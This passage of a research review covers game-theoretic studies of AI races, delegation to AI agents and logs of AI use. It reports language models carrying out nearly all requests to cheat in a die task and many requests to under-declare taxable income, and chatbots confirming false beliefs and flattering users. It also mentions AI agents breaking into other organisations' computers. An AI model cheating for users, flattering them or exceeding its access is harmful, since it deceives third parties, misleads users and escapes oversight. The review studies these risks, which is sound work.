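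A shared disaster would harm careful players too, and this could change behaviour in either direction. People might take more care if their choices could ruin somebody else. They might also decide that restraint is pointless if a reckless rival can ruin them anyway, as the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model do. The experiment can't show which is more likely, and Domingos and Han list the private risk among its limitations.

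The players also had only about £2 at stake in the race and, unlike company leaders, knew the exact odds of a setback.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. A model can return a valid move without keeping track of the race, so the researchers first tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 685 questions about the game.

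| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Working out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model knew the rules but could rarely apply them as the race went on. Its moves also changed when the researchers presented the same game differently. In one test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model various stories about what the race was for. Six of the stories changed how it played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. A player who understood the game would have no reason to treat the letters differently.

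The researchers did not give this test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's. Some of those models are much more capable and may follow the game far better, but the study doesn't establish this.

The seven models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were unsafe 22 and 33 per cent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table shows how often players were unsafe at each maximum risk, along with the prediction of an evolutionary model by Domingos and Han. Its figures for people start from the second round.

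| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor any of these language models show the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts between 60 and 90 per cent. Domingos and Han could bring the prediction closer to people's behaviour only by assuming that players copy successful strategies much less reliably and try random ones more often.

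Claude Opus 5 did switch, but apparently at a lower risk. It chose the unsafe option in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never in high-risk ones. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it was mostly safe at 60 per cent risk too. In the table of expected totals, this pattern gives both players the most. But each model played against a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier. The same model might do worse against a rival that behaves differently.

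A model can match people's average behaviour without being a good stand-in for them. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of unsafe choices, 54 per cent, was almost the same as people's, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the program's predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51 per cent, close to people's, although it made unsafe choices much less often than they did.

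People also varied more from one another than the models did. The researchers sorted the opening five rounds of 760 players, human and artificial, into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore leave out the unusual developer, who may be the one that starts a race or refuses to join it.

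A short description of the company's executive changed the models' play far more than the risk of ruin changed people's. The researchers described the executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the five models tested this way, going from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to how they played. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, whoever writes the agents' instructions could greatly influence how carefully those companies develop AI. That might strengthen human control, but it would concentrate that control among a few people, and a carelessly worded instruction could have large effects.

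Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, but the payoffs also differed between the races, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

Han and colleagues point out that similar behaviour does not imply similar thinking, so even a model that reproduced human choices exactly might arrive at them differently. Each result is also evidence about AI agents themselves, but only about one version of a model with one set of instructions.

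### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the trust game of Alalawi and colleagues. In each game, the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communication between them.

In one version, users had the option of adopting AI only if the regulator had a record of enforcement. The evolutionary model predicts that this works when enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 and fails when it reduces it by 5. The table shows the most common outcome when the game lasted one round.

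| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Adoption, compliance and enforcement | Adoption, compliance and enforcement | Refusal, violation and no enforcement |
| 5 | Refusal, violation and no enforcement | Adoption, compliance and enforcement | Refusal, violation and no enforcement |

In theory, the cost of enforcement decides the outcome, but it made little difference to either language model. Each model matches the theory in one row only because it behaves much the same in both rows.

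The payoffs do not easily explain why Mistral's users refused. A user who adopts on this condition gets 0 if the regulator doesn't enforce the rules. If it does, she gains 4 when the developer complies and, in the riskier version of the game, loses 0.4 when the developer doesn't. Refusing is therefore better in that version only if she thinks a developer facing enforcement is more than ten times as likely to break the rules as to follow them. In the less risky version, even unsafe AI is worth 0.8 to her, so she can't lose by adopting.

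When users cannot see the regulator's record, the theory usually predicts that users adopt AI, developers break the rules and regulators let them. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt. When Mistral played, users tended to adopt, developers to comply and regulators to enforce, even when enforcement cost 5. As the theory predicts, regulators played by GPT-4o enforced more often when the reward for catching violators was larger.

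Playing ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. Mistral's players cooperated less at first and then recovered, and its users mostly adopted AI on the same condition that had deterred them in a single round. The researchers also gave one player a personality, such as a strict regulator or a user who avoids risk. With most personalities, both models settled on an outcome in which users refused AI, developers violated the rules and regulators did not enforce them, though GPT-4o had cooperated under the same payoffs without personalities.

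Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed public distrust of regulators from their training data, or may be poor at the mathematics, but their design cannot separate the two explanations. Tests by Pham and colleagues make the second plausible, since they show that a model that has correct information about every payoff in a game can still fail to work out the consequences.

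In later work, language models still did not reliably behave as the theory predicts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended the approach to simpler games, including a prisoner's dilemma with larger and smaller payoffs. According to Pham and colleagues, a related study found that cooperation varied with the model, the language of the instructions and the size of the payoffs. It also found that cooperation could change in the opposite direction from the evolutionary prediction.

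The inconsistency matters for any public body that wants to use AI to help design its rules. An official who simulated the effects of a regulation with GPT-4o would have seen much the same outcome whether enforcement was cheap or very expensive, and would have seen the reverse with Mistral Large. The choice of model would have determined the result, perhaps without the official noticing. Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating the governance of AI.

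### Role-play with governments and companies

Role-play allows moves that these games leave out, such as spying, lying and going to war. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, most often from the United States and China. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe freely and keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

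*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about risks from AI. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance.

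Several patterns recurred in the games. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams spied on each other, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and the losing side often used military force to stop its rival from deploying it. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation. Teams usually cooperated only when governments made them, and deception was common even then.

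Some of these events resemble predictions from the formal models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a losing side to attack in their account of deterrence by sabotage, and a company that talks about safety while racing fits the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma. But this doesn't confirm the models, because the people who ran the exercise shared many of the same ideas and designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Three facilitators decided whether players' actions succeeded, later identified the recurring themes, and co-wrote the paper. If a facilitator expects agreements to be fragile, agreements in the game may break more often.

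Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases and took steps to limit them. A fourth author, who had run none of the games, led the review, and each facilitator listed themes alone before the group compared them. But the facilitators had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They had also exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

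The exercise also had no comparison group. To test whether inspections make agreements last, for example, researchers could randomly include inspectors in some of a set of otherwise identical games and have outsiders who don't know the hypothesis judge the results. The 43 games suggest which comparisons are worth making, but they provide little evidence about public control because no team represents voters, users or countries outside the race.

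## Experiments on delegating decisions to AI

A person who lets an AI agent act for her usually cannot change course while it acts. This reduces her control, but it can also stop her from abandoning a good plan out of anger or fear that others will cheat. Several experiments compare people who make strategic choices themselves with people who delegate those choices to an agent.

### A shared target and a shared loss

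The collective-risk dilemma is a game about avoiding a loss that threatens a whole group, such as damage from climate change. In the version used in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose that money.

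If everyone gives 2 in every round, the group reaches 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep only 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a player gains by giving the last 20 units when the others have given their share, but can't reach the target alone when they give nothing. The group can also succeed if one player gives nothing and the other five give 24 each, in which case those five keep 16 each and the free rider keeps 40.

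In some groups, people chose one of five agents to play the whole game for them. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). A fourth gave only if the other players had together given at least 10 in the previous round, and a fifth only if they had given 10 or less. In other groups, people programmed an agent with similar rules. None of these agents was a language model.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
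|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Delegation seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. Of the 23 groups made up entirely of agents, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to the two conditions.

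A group can succeed even when its members contribute very unequally. For example, three agents that always give 4 and three that always give 0 reach the target of 120 exactly, but the owners of the first three end up with nothing while the others keep 40 each. Payoffs varied more in the groups with agents than in the groups of people. Most people who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had chosen one.

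People also misjudged what agents contributed. In mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the 15 human players thought people had given more than the agents, but the agents had given very slightly more. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can blame agents unfairly.

### Agents that commit but miss

A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found no general advantage for agents. Its 460 participants, in groups of four, either played for themselves or programmed an agent. Each group had a target of 80 and faced a 50 per cent chance of loss if it missed the target.

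With these numbers, each player is certain to keep 20 if everyone gives 20, and has an even chance of keeping 40 if everyone gives nothing, so the expected payoffs are equal. Players do much worse if the group falls just short. If it collects 78, they have given nearly the full amount and still face the gamble, so each can expect only about 10.

When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round, 91 per cent of human groups reached the target, compared with about half of agent groups. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates did not clearly differ. Agents gave more in total than people did in this second game, but in the first game they overshot the target by 12 units on average.

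People could watch the account and adjust their contributions, while agents followed rules written in advance. The agents' owners could not foresee how four sets of rules would combine. Nearly all the agents had rules that responded to what others gave, but some still paid far more than others. As in the earlier experiment, delegation increased inequality within groups.

The researchers then had the same groups play a second game, which the players had not expected. Delegators could first see one another's programs and rewrite their own. Delegators in groups that had failed the first game gave more in the second, and their groups did about as well as the groups that had succeeded. Among people who played for themselves, groups that had failed were less likely to succeed the second time, but only seven of these groups had failed the first game, so this comparison rests on few cases.

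Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators may see a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal. Reading the programs could have encouraged this view, since most agents that gave little were not designed to exploit anyone. But every delegator could read the programs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of delegating.

The result also limits how widely a model from the same research group applies. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) compares people who make random slips during the game with people who make mistakes when they set up an agent. In the model, programming an agent leads to more success than playing directly if the error rate is below about 16 per cent, and choosing a ready-made agent is better up to about 45 per cent. The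 model assumes six players and a 90 per cent risk, so the newer experiment doesn't refute it. But the model treats people's departures from their strategy as errors, while in the experiment such changes probably helped people hit the target.

### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

An agent can also make it easier to do something its owner would not do herself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

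One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a simple machine agent, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the agent | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

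A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write down a false number. The researchers argue that such vague instructions let people profit from a lie without feeling that they told it. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

The percentages also depend partly on how many dishonest options each method offered. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main result held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction in almost the same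 way as in the first.

### What agents did with dishonest requests

In another study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the language model than from the human, but the two kinds of agent responded differently.

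When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of them and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. About half of the human agents reported the die rolls honestly instead, although they would have earned more by complying. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so the wording did not explain it.

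The researchers repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Language models carried out about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. In the tax task, people also asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 83 per cent of income and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

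Some safeguards against cheating worked better than others. In the die task, three of the four models still complied with most requests for full cheating after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. This approach requires developers to foresee each kind of cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

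These language models were directly but not socially aligned. An employer who replaced people with them would no longer face the refusals that many human agents gave.

### Agents that bargain for people

In bargaining, delegation can benefit people who didn't delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to her. Everyone played three games, with the same language model serving as advisor, coach or delegate. The advisor proposed a move that the player could change, the coach commented on the player's own proposal, and the delegate made the move for her. Players decided on every turn whether to use the model.

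More players preferred the advisor (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), but only groups with access to the delegate earned significantly more in total than groups without AI. The model's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions.

A cautious change to a trade proposed by an AI can reduce a group's total gain. Suppose Ana values a green chip at 3 and a red one at 1, while Ben values both at 2. The AI proposes that she give him six red chips for three green ones, so she gains 3 and he gains 6. If she changes this to three red chips for two green ones, she still gains 3 but he gains only 2, so the group's total gain falls from 9 to 5.

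In the experiment, delegates made better offers available to everyone, and players without assistance earned about 22 per cent more as a result. The evidence that delegating benefited the player who did it was weaker. The game also assigned each player's values, which avoids the common problem of people struggling to explain what they want.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who could not approve or stop a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

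People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale of fairness, deals made by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the goods they got through Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how the general public would react. But the models were assigned at random, so the price differences are fairly good evidence that a better model gets better terms.

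In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The researchers call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). Someone without this skill, or without access to a good model, could therefore lose bargaining power even though her agent obeys her.

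### Who sets the rule, and who can see or change it

Some effects of delegation come from deciding in advance, which doesn't require AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with others directly. They behaved just as fairly when they had no agent but had to state beforehand what they would do in every possible situation. This supports the view that delegation can work as a commitment. Such a commitment strengthens a person's agency if she chose the rule and understands it, but much less if a company chose it for her.

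A binding rule also prevents people from correcting an agent's mistakes. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a final veto would have let him stop the purchase. But a veto also lets people reject good proposals, as the players in the chip game did. Zhu and colleagues suggest making the agent's proposal the default, which takes effect unless the user objects within a set time. The user could still stop a proposal, but only if she paid attention.

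Whether others can see an agent's rule matters as much as whether its owner can change it. Suppose five players in the six-person dilemma know that the sixth player's agent will always give 4. They can exploit its generosity by giving only 16 each, which still reaches the target and leaves each of them with 24 and the agent's owner with nothing. If they know that the agent stops giving whenever the other five give less than 10 in a round, they can't rely on it to make up for them, which can discourage them from exploiting it. Han and colleagues review experiments in which people did exploit artificial partners they expected to cooperate.

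People may also react to the mere presence of an AI agent. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played games of trust, bargaining and cooperation. They were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew their partner was a language model. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that when players could delegate secretly, they did so for 41 per cent of decisions on average, and payoffs were about the same as between people who knew they were dealing with a person. Players may therefore get less cooperation if they reveal that they are using an agent, which gives them a reason to hide it. If they do, their partners cannot choose whether to deal with a machine.

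## Records of how people use AI systems

The people in these experiments knew that researchers were watching, and most had only small sums at stake. AI companies keep logs of how people use AI for their own work and problems. Outsiders can rarely see these logs, so figures about a product often come from the company that sells it.

### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, all with Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The two lead authors worked for Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

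The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy above nature when she otherwise would not, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

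This is different from losing the ability to decide. A user who follows bad advice could have refused it, while an employee may understand her position perfectly but be unable to decide because her company lets an AI system overrule her. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

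Of the three kinds of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

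Users usually asked for the answers that put them at risk. They sought confirmation of a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and most of these users kept believing it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written, which they later regretted.

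These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would also count as within one level. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few such errors can noticeably inflate their rate. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is truly severe, and the model finds all of these but also wrongly rates one in every 4,000 conversations as severe. The reported rate would be 0.075 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent, and a third of the cases rated as severe would be false. Other errors lower the count. The first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and users who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

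### Rising rates and higher ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

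A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping. The people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 7.1 per cent, although nobody's judgement is at greater risk.

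Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead them to false beliefs, judgements that were not their own, or actions against their values. Ratings were also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

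If users reward answers that weaken their judgement, a developer competing for their approval has a reason to supply them. Suppose two developers have 50 users each, and each user is worth 1. A chatbot that flatters people attracts 10 users from a candid rival, but 4 of its users later regret its advice and give up chatbots.

| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
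| A flatters | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains 6 by flattering users, whatever the other does. Flattery would stop being profitable if it drove away more than 10 users. Switching providers would not protect users from a bias that both providers share.

The study supports only one step of this argument, that such conversations get higher ratings. It does not show that the risky answers caused those ratings, because nobody rated an alternative answer to the same question. It also does not show that users choose a chatbot for this reason.

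Sharma and colleagues tested whether the incentive reaches training. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that Anthropic's preference model scored highest. Stricter selection did not much change how often the answers were disempowering. This preference model therefore passed on little, if any, of the bias in users' ratings, but it did not correct for disempowerment either.

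The researchers published their prompts and rating scales so that others could study other products. Related work from 2026 has not repeated the measurement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) responds to the study by matching a teaching framework to its categories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations, but only from severe cases, so it cannot show how common such cases are. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues staged 56 conversations with two ChatGPT models for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The models behaved very differently in the public chat interface than in the programming interface that researchers normally test, which is a good reason to study records of real use.

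### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about 5 per instruction from a novice, so a user who delegates heavily has not necessarily lost command of the task.

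Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action, unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. These figures cover only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

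More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but the logs do not record whether anyone is watching. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections. In 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

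*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users interrupted the agent at a similar rate, in 4.5 per cent of turns, but objected to its output in 45.7 per cent. People seem to correct an agent mostly after it has acted, which works only if they can undo its actions. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that businesses and programmers had built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

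Frequent permission requests may make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

In a controlled test, a research firm hired 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

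The result resembles Tong's warehouse example, in which an operator who is asked too many routine questions goes back to approving every grab. In the first off-switch example, an overseer who approved every good action but caught only 13.6 per cent of harmful ones would raise the expected value from 4 to about 4.5, while one who caught all of them would raise it to 8.

An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in its article it cites the test as a reason for the change. The check may prevent more accidents than inattentive users would. But for everyone who keeps the default setting, Anthropic largely decides which actions are too dangerous. Users can still switch back to approving each action themselves.

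### Code review under a mandate to double output

Software companies usually have a second programmer review each code change before accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) it accepted per engineer each month.

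By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An automated tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
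| A human reviewer approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but not enough to keep up with the increase. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, a roughly ninefold increase in number because the total had also tripled.

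The mandate rewarded authors for each accepted pull request and left the reviewing to their colleagues, which is an externality. He and colleagues had no similar company without a mandate to compare with, so they cannot say how much of the change in review the mandate caused. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. This suggests that reviewers had too much to read, rather than caring less about AI-written code.

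The thinner review caused no visible drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss defects and code that has become hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement. The rate for those with AI involvement was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active users may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The researchers could not yet detect any AI involvement in early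 2024, so these people were working with less review than others even before it appeared in the data.

### Comparison with the delegation models

Hila's model predicts that people will skip checks to save effort, and that unchecked delegation can become universal. The first prediction is consistent with the behavior of the testers who approved dangerous commands and the reviewers who approved changes without comment. But unchecked delegation has not become universal in these records. Experienced users interrupt agents more often than new ones, and people still reviewed about two thirds of the pull requests at the company with the mandate. The shared harm that makes the model a dilemma has not appeared in the available measures of quality either.

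By Moon and Boudreaux's measures, some decisive coalitions at the company with the mandate lost a human member. Before AI became common, a change usually went through two people, its author and a reviewer. By April 2026, one person with a set of AI tools could settle nearly a third of changes. If silent approvals are a formality, the true share is closer to four fifths.

Usage logs cannot show whether someone who regrets sending a message written by a chatbot would have done better without it. She might have written a worse one herself, or taken equally bad advice from a friend. He et al. were able to compare developers' output before and after they adopted AI, but output does not measure judgement. To test AI's effect on judgement, a trial would have to withhold AI from a random selection of decisions and compare the results.

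The logs also cannot show whether people could take control back. At the April 2026 level of output, the company's staff would have to review 31 per cent more pull requests to restore the earlier coverage, and comment on 86 per cent more to restore the earlier depth. Those figures measure only the extra work. The company could test whether reviewers still understand the code well enough by switching off its automated reviewers for a week, planting some errors, and counting how many of the errors people catch.

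## What developers and governments did in 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to choose between speed and care with billions of dollars at stake. One leading developer withdrew a promise to pause, two interrupted training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. These choices are more realistic than those in any experiment, but each happened only once, and several possible causes changed within the same few weeks, so nobody can be sure whether the two companies would have interrupted training without the break-ins. This makes the year's events more useful for finding gaps in a game-theoretic model than for confirming it.

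In the game theory models, a promise changes what rivals do only if they can check it and breaking it carries a large penalty. The main steps developers and governments took in 2026 were weak by that standard.

| Step | Conditional on others? | Who could check it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge to pause | Partly, since it allowed exceptions if others were reckless | Mainly Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
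| Training pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Mainly the companies themselves | None, because neither had promised these pauses in advance |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No, though OpenAI promised them only after Anthropic had | The evaluators, if they get enough access | Loss of reputation |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | Auditors whom the companies hire | Loss of reputation, with no formal penalty |
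| US–China channel for AI incidents | Yes, it needs both governments | The two governments | Loss of trust |

### A pledge its author could rewrite

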